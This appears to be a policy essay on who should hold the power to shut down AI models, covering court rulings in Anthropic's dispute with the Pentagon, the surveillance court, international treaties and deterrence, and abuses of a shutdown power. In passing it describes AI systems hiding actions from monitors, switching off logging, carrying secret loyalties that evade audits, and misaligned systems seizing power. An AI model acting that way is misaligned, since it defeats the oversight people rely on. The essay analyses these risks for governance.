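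If a court follows *Corley*, the government's reasons for a shutdown will matter more than the technology. Officials who stopped a model because it could break into hospital computers would probably succeed, as long as the order did not restrict much more speech than necessary. If they stopped it because they disliked its political answers, they would almost certainly lose. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, accepting Congress's concern about Chinese access to Americans' data. The Court ruled a week after hearing the case, so it can act quickly when it chooses.

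### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A dispute over military contracts provides the best recent evidence of how judges treat claims about national security and AI. Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses", and it refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk.

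The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On 9 March it challenged one designation in a federal trial court in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit.

Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. She found in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. Anthropic had to show that its speech was a substantial motive for the measures. The government then had to prove that it would have acted anyway, and it could not. Hegseth had publicly accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Days before the designation, he had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply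 Claude, which made little sense if he thought the company was a saboteur.

Lin also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond, because nothing was urgent enough to justify skipping them. The statute covered the risk that an "adversary" would sabotage a system, and she held that openly insisting on contract terms was not sabotage. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available, but the record contained only standard wording saying so and no sign that anyone had considered alternatives. She accepted that courts owe the government deference on national security, but wrote that the "empty invocation" of national security is "not a blank check".

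Anthropic lost its *Youngstown* claim. Lin held that exceeding statutory powers does not by itself raise a constitutional question, and that Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly lacked any constitutional authority of his own. Anyone challenging a shutdown order on this ground would need a much fuller argument.

In the other case, the D.C. Circuit sided with the government from the start. On 8 April, it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military procurement during a war. On 25 September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas and a colleague upheld the designation,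 with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility and that he had stayed within the limits of the statute and the Constitution.

The statutes explain part of the difference. The law at issue in Washington covers manipulation by "any person", not just an adversary. The judges also viewed the same technology differently. At the May hearing, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Katsas suggested setting aside the officials' rhetoric and the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. The Pentagon would still be worried, he said, because "the model is unpredictable". Lin had regarded unpredictability as a reason to distrust every AI model, not Anthropic in particular.

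*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the best argument against Lin's approach, that commanders face uncertainty when a supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do. It does not justify making contractors stop unrelated business with Anthropic, and the government conceded that no statute authorised that part of Hegseth's announcement.

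Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he skipped a notice Congress required (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The full court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the court to agree to the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

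A shutdown order would differ from this dispute in ways that could help a developer. Governments have wide freedom to choose their own suppliers, but a shutdown also stops sales to everyone else. Lin treated the measures that reached beyond contracting as an exercise of sovereign power, so she gave the government less latitude. The D.C. Circuit could hardly call the harm from a shutdown "contained" if thousands of customers lost a service they relied on. The court's willingness to defer to the government still matters, because it would hear challenges under the AI Kill Switch Act.

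Lin's finding of retaliation may also be hard to repeat, because it depended heavily on insults that the president and Hegseth had published. A more careful official with the same motive would cite a jailbreak and leave no evidence of retaliation. The requirement to consider less intrusive measures was useful partly because Lin could check whether it had been met without determining anyone's motive.

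### How well judges would decide

The California case shows that litigation can correct a technical mistake quickly. On 17 March a senior Pentagon official told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. Anthropic explained that it could not access or change a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The official dropped the claim in his next declaration a week later. According to the Northern District of California, the government later conceded that the company had no such access. Officials had not asked Anthropic about this before acting, but in court they had to address its answer.

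Judges also have to give reasons, which companies and later courts can use. They don't sell a product or work for an agency that might want a model for itself. On the competence test, their advantage is therefore in judging whether officials have evidence and have followed the law, but they have no special ability to judge whether a model is dangerous. A judge can appoint an independent expert, but that expert still needs access to the developer's records and time to study them.

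The main weakness of relying on courts is that they are slow. Anthropic waited 17 days for its first ruling in California and 171 days for a final one. In Washington, it waited 30 days to learn that the designation would stay in force and 200 days for a judgment, even though the court had expedited the case. The June export order lasted only 18 days. If Anthropic had sued at once and the court had moved as fast as Lin did in March, it would have got its models back only one day sooner.

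Court review can be quick. Under American law on failing financial companies, a federal court has 24 hours to review a government takeover. But a judge with so little time will mostly check whether the official's reasons make sense, because neither side can properly test the other's evidence. Such a review is worth having if a fuller hearing follows within days. Without one, it is close to what Dyzenhaus calls a grey hole, where legal limits exist but barely constrain officials.

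Secret evidence makes the problem worse. If officials believe that a foreign intelligence service is about to misuse a model, they may show the evidence to the judge alone. The developer then cannot point out that the technique doesn't work or that eight other models can do the same thing. The Pentagon case did not test how a court would handle this, because the government publicly filed its entire record in California.

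### The surveillance court as a model

The United States already has a court for urgent and secret requests. Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to approve surveillance of suspected foreign spies and international terrorists. The Chief Justice chooses its 11 judges from the federal trial courts for terms of up to seven years. Government lawyers apply in secret, and the target neither attends nor learns of the application. In an emergency the Attorney General can start surveillance first but must apply to the court within seven days.

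The court is fast and has kept its secrets well, but critics call it a rubber stamp. From 1979 to 2012 it approved nearly 34,000 applications and refused 11. The low refusal rate is weak evidence on its own, because judges also approve almost all ordinary wiretap requests and officials might not submit applications they expect to lose. The court's presiding judge reported that about a quarter of applications in summer 2013 changed substantially after its staff or judges raised questions.

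The court's known mistakes are better evidence. In 2016 and 2017 its judges approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found at least 17 significant errors or omissions in those applications, and an FBI lawyer admitted altering an email used to prepare the last one. Nobody in the courtroom had any reason to look for evidence in Page's favour. The court also spent years approving the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records. In 2015 an ordinary appeals court held that the statute used to justify the collection did not authorise it. Congress responded that year by creating a panel of outside lawyers whom the surveillance court could ask to argue the other side in important cases.

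A shutdown court could borrow the cleared judges, the constant availability and the short deadline for approving emergency action. It would have much less reason to exclude the company, because a developer has to know about a shutdown order to carry it out, while a spy who learns of a wiretap stops talking. Only the sources of the intelligence need to stay secret, and security-cleared lawyers could examine them on the developer's behalf. The exception is a developer suspected of abusing its own model, because it might copy the weights or delete its logs if warned. In that case, a judge could hear the government alone, have the machines and records secured, and call in the company as soon as they were safe.

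## Giving the decision to an international body

An American court can stop a developer in California but has no authority over one in Shanghai. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). But President Trump told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI (ABC News, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, argued that every country should be free to choose its AI technology and warned against powers seeking "digital hegemony" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026).

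### Why a national order may not be enough

In July 2026 the developer and its victim were both based in the United States. If OpenAI's agents had attacked a hospital in Kenya instead, the Kenyan government could have blocked their traffic but could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests.

A government may also hesitate to stop its own developers if rivals abroad will carry on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause, without enforcement in other countries, would probably gain a couple of years. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that states may refuse to limit themselves unless they can check that others are doing the same.

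The third argument is that an international body could at least give the governments of affected foreign users a say in authorising an intervention. Foreign users who lost access to Claude in June 2026 had no vote over the officials responsible.

But that say would be indirect, and many of those governments were not freely elected. An international body also has no police force, so it depends on states to enforce its decisions, and the strongest states can ignore or dominate it. According to UN figures cited by Fudan University, 118 countries had taken part in none of the influential international processes on AI governance. These objections are less serious for a body that only investigates accidents, which needs far less authority than one that can order a shutdown.

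### What existing bodies can do

The UN Security Council comes closest to having worldwide power to intervene. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can require all states to cut trade or communications with a target and can authorise military force. It has interpreted "threat to the peace" broadly. In 2004 it required every state to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists, and in 2014 it called the Ebola epidemic a threat to international peace and security. It could treat an escaped AI system the same way and require every government to shut down copies on its territory.

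A Council decision of this kind needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it, even one aimed at itself. Two of the five, the United States and China, are home to most frontier developers. The Council therefore could not force either country to stop one of its own models. It might still act against an agent that nobody controlled, or against a developer in a country that has no veto and no permanent member willing to use one on its behalf.

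The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, has inspectors but cannot compel a state to do anything. If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the agency's board can report it to the Security Council. In 1992 inspectors found signs that North Korea had made more plutonium than it had declared. The agency demanded access to two more sites in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in April the board referred the case to the Council. The Council only called on North Korea to reconsider.

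A deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme from 1994 until 2002. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors and left the treaty, and in February 2003 the board referred it to the Council again. The Council did not impose sanctions under Chapter VII until October 2006, five days after North Korea's first nuclear test. The inspectors had discovered the problem within months of their first visit, and their evidence helped bring about the freeze. Enforcement failed because the states that could have applied pressure did not agree to do so in time. An AI inspectorate that reported to the same Council would have the same weakness and much less than thirteen years to get a response.

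The director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an international health emergency after consulting a committee of experts, and can then issue recommendations that lapse after three months unless renewed. Governments need not follow them. When the WHO declared an emergency over COVID-19 in January 2020, it advised against restricting travel, but many governments restricted it anyway. The United States left the organisation in January 2026.

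A similar official for AI would still be useful. The WHO's director-general gains no power to command anyone by declaring an emergency, which satisfies the Roman rule that whoever declares an emergency should not benefit from it. In July, a trusted outsider might have traced the attack on Hugging Face to OpenAI sooner, given access to both companies' records. But the WHO relies heavily on governments to report outbreaks, and an AI equivalent would need a better source than developers' own reports.

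### The UN and Council of Europe bodies for AI

None of the new international bodies for AI has the power to intervene. The UN General Assembly created two of them in August 2025. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity and report to governments, according to the United Nations. Its annual reports must be "non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but cannot tell anyone to stop a model. In September the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026).

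The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, is a recurring meeting. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first one in Geneva in July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Officials described it as a complement to existing initiatives, not a way to centralise governance, and its mandate excludes military uses of AI (Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*).

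The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up the first binding international treaty on AI. By mid-June 2026 it had 21 signatories (Council of Europe, 2026), and the EU had ratified it in May. The treaty takes effect only after five signatories have ratified it, including three Council of Europe members. Each party must assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but each government decides for itself and may exempt activities that protect its national security.

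Campaigners want much more than this. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* urged governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026. In November, Canada and other countries reaffirmed their "common responsibility" for safe AI in the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). Such a declaration does not give anyone the right to issue orders.

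### A draft treaty to halt training

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit known for arguing that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty of November 2025 would stop states from developing superintelligence, possibly for decades. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the treaty, and a technical body under a director-general would run it.

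The treaty would limit the computation used to train a model. Outside monitored facilities, it would also ban any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. The last column of the table shows how long a cluster of that size would take at half its theoretical speed.

| Operations used in training | Rule in the draft | Time on the largest unmonitored cluster |
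|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to 15 days |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing, on site | 15 days to 4 years |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions the technical body allows | More than 4 years |

The ban would start at 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the FRONTIER Act's proposed threshold. Limiting computation would not be enough for long, because better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. After three years, a capability that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²², which a small hidden cluster could perform in under two months. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research into better training methods. Otherwise, they argue, governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers.

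If monitoring revealed worrying capabilities or behaviour, the technical body could pause one training run or a class of them until it judged that training could safely continue. Either the United States or China could veto that order. The draft is therefore much stricter before training than during it. A Chinese inspector could prevent an American training run by refusing to sign, but once the run had begun, the American government could veto an order to pause it. A Brazilian company would need both inspectors' signatures, and Brazil would have no veto.

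Any government could accuse another of a breach. The accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Inspectors could demand entry to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the whole Executive Council agreed, so either of the two leading powers could block inspections of its own sites. The draft therefore has both powers run their own verification, using their intelligence agencies. If a state broke the rules, the Council could require more monitoring, demand that the state give up hardware, or call for sanctions. It could also recommend what the draft calls Protective Actions, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres.

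A government could take these actions without the Council's permission, but it would need credible evidence and would have to publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. The Council would review the action, though not necessarily beforehand. Because the United States and China can veto most other remedies, enforcement between them would depend on the threat that one might attack the other's data centres. A state could leave the treaty with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and others could still attack it if it resumed.

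The draft would do little about incidents like the one in July, because it restricts training models but not running existing ones. Scher and colleagues accept that governments will need more intrusive controls once a model can cause a catastrophe just by running. Their plan depends on training stopping before that point, which becomes a less safe assumption as models improve.

### An inspection agency

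Others propose a body closer to the IAEA, with a narrower job. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a proposal for a UN-convened agency that would begin work by 2028, after negotiations between the United States and China. It also describes a possible multilateral body in which member states would negotiate safety standards, mechanisms built into chips would certify compliance without revealing what a company was working on, and auditors would visit when someone disputed the result.

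*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers three common criticisms of such an agency. One is that states agreed about the danger of nuclear weapons in 1957 but do not agree about AI. The paper argues that the main powers do accept that frontier AI could threaten national security, although scientists are still unsure about future models. Another criticism is that software is intangible and therefore hard to inspect. The paper argues that training AI requires very expensive equipment and a great deal of energy, which inspectors can look for. That answer is persuasive for training but not for a finished model, because counting chips does not show how many copies of the model exist.

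The remaining criticism is that the IAEA itself failed. North Korea shows that it failed at enforcement but not at detection, so an AI agency would need some other way to put pressure on states. In 2023 Robert Trager and colleagues suggested using trade. They proposed an international organisation that would certify countries whose regulation met its standards. Members would refuse to buy AI products from uncertified countries or sell them chips. Exclusion would hurt most countries, but it would hurt the United States and China much less, since the United States has a huge home market and designs the leading chips, and China is building its own chips.

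### Bostrom's argument for global governance

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has made a more general case for strong international authority. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, such as a nuclear weapon that anyone could build from simple materials. Bostrom hypothesises that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless it leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition".

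That condition has three features: states cannot reliably prevent small groups from committing terrible crimes, the world cannot reliably solve its most serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would choose destruction. Bostrom thinks solving the first problem would require extremely effective preventive policing, perhaps with everyone wearing a monitoring device. Solving the second would require effective global governance, able to overrule a state even on matters it considers vital.

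AI could cause either problem. An open-weight model that helped anyone build a weapon would resemble the easy nuclear bomb, and one state that refused to police its territory could endanger all the others. A race in which each government took risks because its rivals did would be a failure of coordination. By Bostrom's argument, the Security Council's veto would then be a fatal defect, because it protects the states that are racing.

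Bostrom does not claim to have proved the hypothesis, and he accepts that surveillance and global governance carry serious risks. The main one, which the economist Bryan Caplan had already described in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), is that a tyrannical world government might last indefinitely because, unlike past tyrannies, it would have no rivals that could defeat it or show its subjects a better life. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp object in *Democratising Risk* (2021) that a small and unrepresentative group of thinkers has too much influence over how humanity defines and manages existential risks.

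Caplan's objection is strong against a world government with general powers. It is weaker against a body that could only stop a defined kind of AI system, although even that body would need to see inside data centres everywhere, and whoever controlled it could exempt their own. Bostrom's argument also depends on whether there is an undiscovered technology that would, by default, destroy the civilisation that invents it. If this is uncertain, anyone designing such a body has to weigh a possible catastrophe against a possible permanent tyranny, and past experience is little help in judging outcomes this extreme.

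### Acting against another state's project

If no international body can order a halt, a government may be tempted to impose one by force. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data* lists three exceptions: the target state consents, the Security Council authorises the force, or a state is defending itself against an actual or imminent armed attack.

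The classic test of imminence comes from an 1837 incident in which British forces destroyed an American steamboat, the *Caroline*, that was supplying Canadian rebels. The American secretary of state wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A rival's training run is unlikely to pass that test. The law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen conclude in the Lieber Institute's analysis that China's development of AI is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States.

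Some governments prefer a looser test, under which a threat is imminent if there will be no later chance to stop it. A domestic court can check how officials apply that test, but between states each government would decide for itself whether it had met it. Israel made a similar argument when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

MIRI's draft treaty invokes the right of self-defence to justify its Protective Actions. States that join could perhaps consent in advance to measures on their own territory, but a treaty cannot remove the rights of states that never joined, and the UN Charter takes precedence over other agreements. A strike on a non-member's data centre would therefore need a separate legal justification, which the draft cannot provide.

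A state can more easily argue self-defence once a system is killing people. If an agent on foreign servers were shutting down hospitals and the host government could not or would not stop it, the victim state might claim a right to disable those servers. The United States accepts this "unwilling or unable" doctrine, but many states reject it. The break-in at Hugging Face caused no physical harm and would have fallen far short of justifying self-defence.

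The law on cyber sabotage is less clear. Corn and Jensen think that most such operations would fall short of a use of force, but that some would be unlawful intervention because they coerce another state on matters it is entitled to decide for itself. Others might break no rule. This gives governments more legal room for sabotage than for air strikes, but it doesn't make sabotage more legitimate, because governments don't publish their reasons for covert operations and nobody outside the responsible government can review them.

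Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang nevertheless argue that sabotage could keep the peace. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* restates their argument that great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence alone, so they will stop it with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres and power supplies. If every power expects this, none will try to race ahead.

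MIRI's *Refining MAIM* objects that the proposal lacks clear red lines that rivals could monitor. Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is easy to recognise. An ordinary training run, however, may look the same from outside as a bid for superintelligence, so a nervous government could attack an ordinary project by mistake. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence has some promise as an alternative to a race, but that it would probably slow AI development rather than stop it permanently, and could lead to military escalation.

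In AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply that the tension comes from superintelligence itself and would exist without their proposal. They add that building superintelligence could be considered an act of war. They may be right about how governments would react, but the legal standard in the Charter is an armed attack, and a project that frightens a rival does not meet it.

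Recent practice gives little reason to expect restraint from states. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. American strikes followed nine days later. The finding did not authorise force, but it was convenient for governments that had decided to attack. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes those American strikes, and others in 2026, as part of a pattern of treating the ban on force as optional. States are likely to use an international AI inspectorate's findings in the same way, so its founding treaty should state that a finding of breach does not permit an attack.

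### The international options against the five tests

The Security Council has the strongest legal basis, because nearly every state has accepted the UN Charter, which obliges them to obey the Council's decisions. An inspection agency would need a new treaty, and a unilateral strike would usually have no legal basis.

All of these options have difficulty with authorisation. Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China could amend the treaty for every member without anyone else's consent. The two countries have about a fifth of the world's population, and only the Americans, about 4% of the world's population, could vote out the government that represented them. The Security Council is broader, but its ten elected members cannot override a permanent member's veto. A body in which every state had a vote would be more representative, but the United States and China, which have the most to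 shut down, would be the least likely to join.

An international body could be competent if it had technical staff and a right to see developers' records. States already accept IAEA inspectors in some of their most sensitive facilities. The Security Council has no technical staff for AI, so its members would have to rely on intelligence from the governments in dispute.

The Council is poorly accountable to the people its decisions affect. In 2001 it put a Saudi businessman, Yassin Kadi, on a sanctions list for alleged links to terrorism, and European governments froze his assets without showing him the evidence. The EU's highest court ruled in 2008 that this had violated his right to be heard. The Council appointed an ombudsperson to review such cases and took Kadi off the list in 2012. A developer that the Council wrongly named as dangerous would need a much faster remedy.

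International measures also tend to be too broad to be proportionate. Sanctions on a country for harbouring one dangerous model would mostly hurt people who had nothing to do with it. A halt to all large training runs would affect medicine and science everywhere, perhaps for decades, so it could be proportionate only if the danger were as great as MIRI believes.

States could agree on something narrower without settling that dispute. The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime already requires its roughly 80 member countries to keep a contact point open at all hours for urgent requests, such as requests to preserve evidence. China and Russia have not joined. A similar agreement for AI could require each government to respond within hours when another asked it to preserve logs, identify who was running a system, or use its own law to stop the system. If a system on INF Tech's chips in Indonesia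 became dangerous, American officials would know whom to call, and Indonesia's elected government would decide what to do.

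## How the power to intervene can be used to seize control

An official who can stop dangerous AI systems can also stop systems that are merely inconvenient. The more people depend on AI for their work and their information, the more that official gains by deciding who may use it. In mild cases, abuse of this power might only favour one company over another. In the worst case, it could help a small group take control of a state, or keep a government in office against the voters' wishes.

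### Six ways to misuse the power

An official who wants a model off the market before an election could use a false emergency to remove it. The official needs an incident that appears to meet the legal trigger, but would seldom have to invent one, because models misbehave often. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a coding agent that switched off a logging tool might qualify. The official classifies the evidence, announces that a system has escaped control and orders a shutdown. Experts may show that the danger was trivial, but only after the election. Schmitt defined the sovereign as whoever decides when there is an emergency, and this official would also control most of the evidence for one.

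An official can also apply a sound rule selectively. Suppose five companies' models share a flaw, and the official orders only the company whose founders fund the opposition to withdraw its model. Its customers move to the other four companies, which learn that they might be punished too if they fund the opposition. The order may rest on accurate evidence, so a court that reviews it in isolation could find nothing wrong. In June 2026 at least eight other models could reproduce the demonstration at issue, but officials publicly restricted only Anthropic's. That does not prove favouritism, even though a judge later found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic. To detect selective enforcement, a reviewer would have to compare how officials treated similar models.

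A threat can achieve more than an order and leaves less evidence. An official tells a developer in private that its main model might qualify for a shutdown, then asks for something else, such as users' conversations or a version of the model that will do surveillance work. A company with $185 million a day at stake, as Anthropic had in the third quarter, may well agree. A court then has no order to review, and the users harmed by the deal may never learn of it. Such pressure can be illegal. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf. But a court can stop the coercion only if someone knows about the threat and is willing to sue.

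Officials may also decide that a model is too useful to switch off. They could order the developer to suspend it and keep the weights as evidence, send inspectors to check, then copy the weights and run the model themselves. The government would then be the model's only user, while the public believed it was off. The Kill Switch Act would authorise some of these steps. It would require a company under an order to preserve the weights, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security inspect the site and subpoena documents. It does not authorise officials to take or run a model, but a government lawyer might argue that a file of weights is a document.

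A shutdown could also weaken the institutions that check a government. Suppose a congressional committee relies on a hosted model to search two million emails about a cabinet secretary. If officials withdraw the model a week before the hearing, the committee's staff must read the emails themselves. Thousands of unrelated customers would lose access too, which would help hide the motive. Anthropic has told a court that it cannot access or change a model once the Pentagon has installed it, so a shutdown order could take Claude away from every judge and reporter but leave the military's copies running.

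The last danger is that an attacker takes control of the switch. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) argues that a mandatory switch would cause the disaster it is meant to prevent. How likely that is depends on the design. If chips stop working unless a regulator renews a digital key, an attacker who captures the regulator's system could disable data centres across the country just as defenders needed AI to respond. The Kill Switch Act is safer in this respect because each company would operate its own controls. An attacker would have to break into the companies separately or send them a convincing forged order. But a company that must act as soon as practicable has little time to check that an order is genuine.

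### A safety clause that could reach critics

Officials might attract less attention by leaving a model on and cutting off particular people. Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a company must be able to suspend any "account, user, or use pattern" that the company or the Secretary identifies as a risk. The clause has a good purpose, since suspending one criminal's account does far less harm than withdrawing a model from everyone. But the risk can be "a violation of law or the terms of service" as well as a dangerous incident.

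Companies write terms of service to protect themselves, and these contracts often forbid a great deal. The clause also requires only a risk that someone will break the terms. Congressman Ted Lieu presented the bill as a response to systems that can cause catastrophic harm, but a breach of contract rarely causes such harm.

Suppose a newspaper uses a covered model to search leaked files about a government department, and the model's terms forbid uploading other people's private information. The Secretary could proceed as follows:

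1. A coding agent built on the same model hides an action from a monitoring tool. The Secretary consults the two other officials and determines that a covered incident "has occurred".
2. The Secretary identifies the newspaper's account as posing a risk of a terms-of-service violation. The Secretary could instead identify a "use pattern", such as analysing leaked government documents, which would catch every other newspaper doing the same.
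3. The Secretary orders the company to suspend those accounts, with a penalty of up to $20 million a day for refusing.
4. The company complies and, as far as practicable, tells the newspaper about the order.

Under the bill, only the company, not the newspaper, could ask the Secretary to reconsider or challenge the order in the D.C. Circuit. The company has little reason to spend money defending one customer. The bill also exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, so other reporters could not use those laws to get the company's account of whom it had suspended. The exemption does not cover what the Secretary writes, but officials could try to withhold the order on other grounds.

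The newspaper would still have a good case under the First Amendment. The bill also requires orders to be proportionate to the incident, and a court would probably find suspending an uninvolved customer disproportionate. These protections would work best against a crude attempt, and a Secretary who suspended 3,000 accounts, 2,990 of them belonging to real criminals, would be much harder to challenge. Congress could remove most of the danger by deleting the reference to terms of service, limiting suspensions to accounts connected with the incident, and letting suspended users appeal.

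### Coups that need few people

A ruler who silenced critics would still need many people to carry out his orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this limit on power. Coup plotters have needed soldiers to occupy buildings, officials to keep the government running and technicians to keep communications open. Any of these people can refuse, delay or warn others, so the plotters must win over many of them or at least keep them from resisting. If AI systems can do this work instead, a very small group, or even one person, could attempt a coup in an established democracy.

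Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways people could use AI to seize control. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only him. The leaders of an AI project could give their systems secret loyalties, so that the systems pass every test but serve someone else once in use. Or a few people could get exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them for hacking, planning and persuasion until nobody could resist.

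The last two dangers can arise inside a company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) gives the example of an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted access to their company's next model before anyone outside has seen it, and gradually start using it for their own ends. Secret loyalties may be hard to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances. Testers who did not know which politician to look for failed to detect the loyalty, though checks on the training data did better.

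The power to shut down AI models could help a group seize control or stop it from doing so. A government that suspended every frontier model except those it controlled would give itself exclusive access to frontier AI. But an outside official with the power to stop a model might be the only person able to interrupt an executive's plot, if the official could also inspect the training data and was not part of the plot.

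Sceptics can reply that AI cannot occupy a capital by itself. Plotters would need AI-controlled weapons or AI-run ministries, which would take years to build and require funding from legislatures. That gives a democracy time to block these systems, but only if it recognises the danger while soldiers and officials can still refuse orders. Plotters could also use AI to replace only the soldiers who disobeyed.

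Another objection is that the plotters would have to trust their AI. One commenter on the LessWrong forum, where the argument appeared, thinks anyone attempting such a coup would make it easy for misaligned systems to take power, because few people would be left to control them. That risk should deter careful plotters, but it will not deter those who overrate their control, and it makes their attempt more dangerous for everyone else.

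For a shutdown power, the most important objection is that other people will have AI too. If several companies and public bodies have models of similar ability, a plotter's systems will face others that can detect hacking and expose false claims. In that case, Davidson and his colleagues' argument is much weaker, and they recommend sharing access to advanced systems among several parties. But shutting down only some of these systems could destroy that balance.

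### A more powerful presidency

A president might gain much of this power without breaking the law. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025), a lecture republished by the Institute for Law and AI, describes five ways AI could expand presidential power.

- Emergencies would become continuous, because foreign attackers would always have AI too. Surveillance that began during a two-day crisis would stay in place for the next one.
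- Officials could detect and pursue every breach of the law. Congress often set harsh penalties on the assumption that prosecutors would ignore minor cases.
- The government could flood public debate with messages written for each citizen. The First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech.
- Military and intelligence decisions would become harder to oversee, since AI systems whose reasoning nobody can explain would operate behind official secrecy and finish before Congress heard of them.
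- A model trained on the president's speeches and orders could check every memo in the government against his preferences, including on matters he had never considered.

The first four would let a president do more, while the fifth would give him much tighter control over how some three million federal employees use their powers. Rozenshtein argues that presidents have until now found the bureaucracy almost impossible to direct, and that its delays and expert dissent have protected the public. He cites an early case from 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency used a Meta model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering them a chance to resign. He also warns that the president's own AI systems may soon assess threats and help decide what counts as an emergency. A president with a shutdown power could then rely on a finding from a system his staff had trained.

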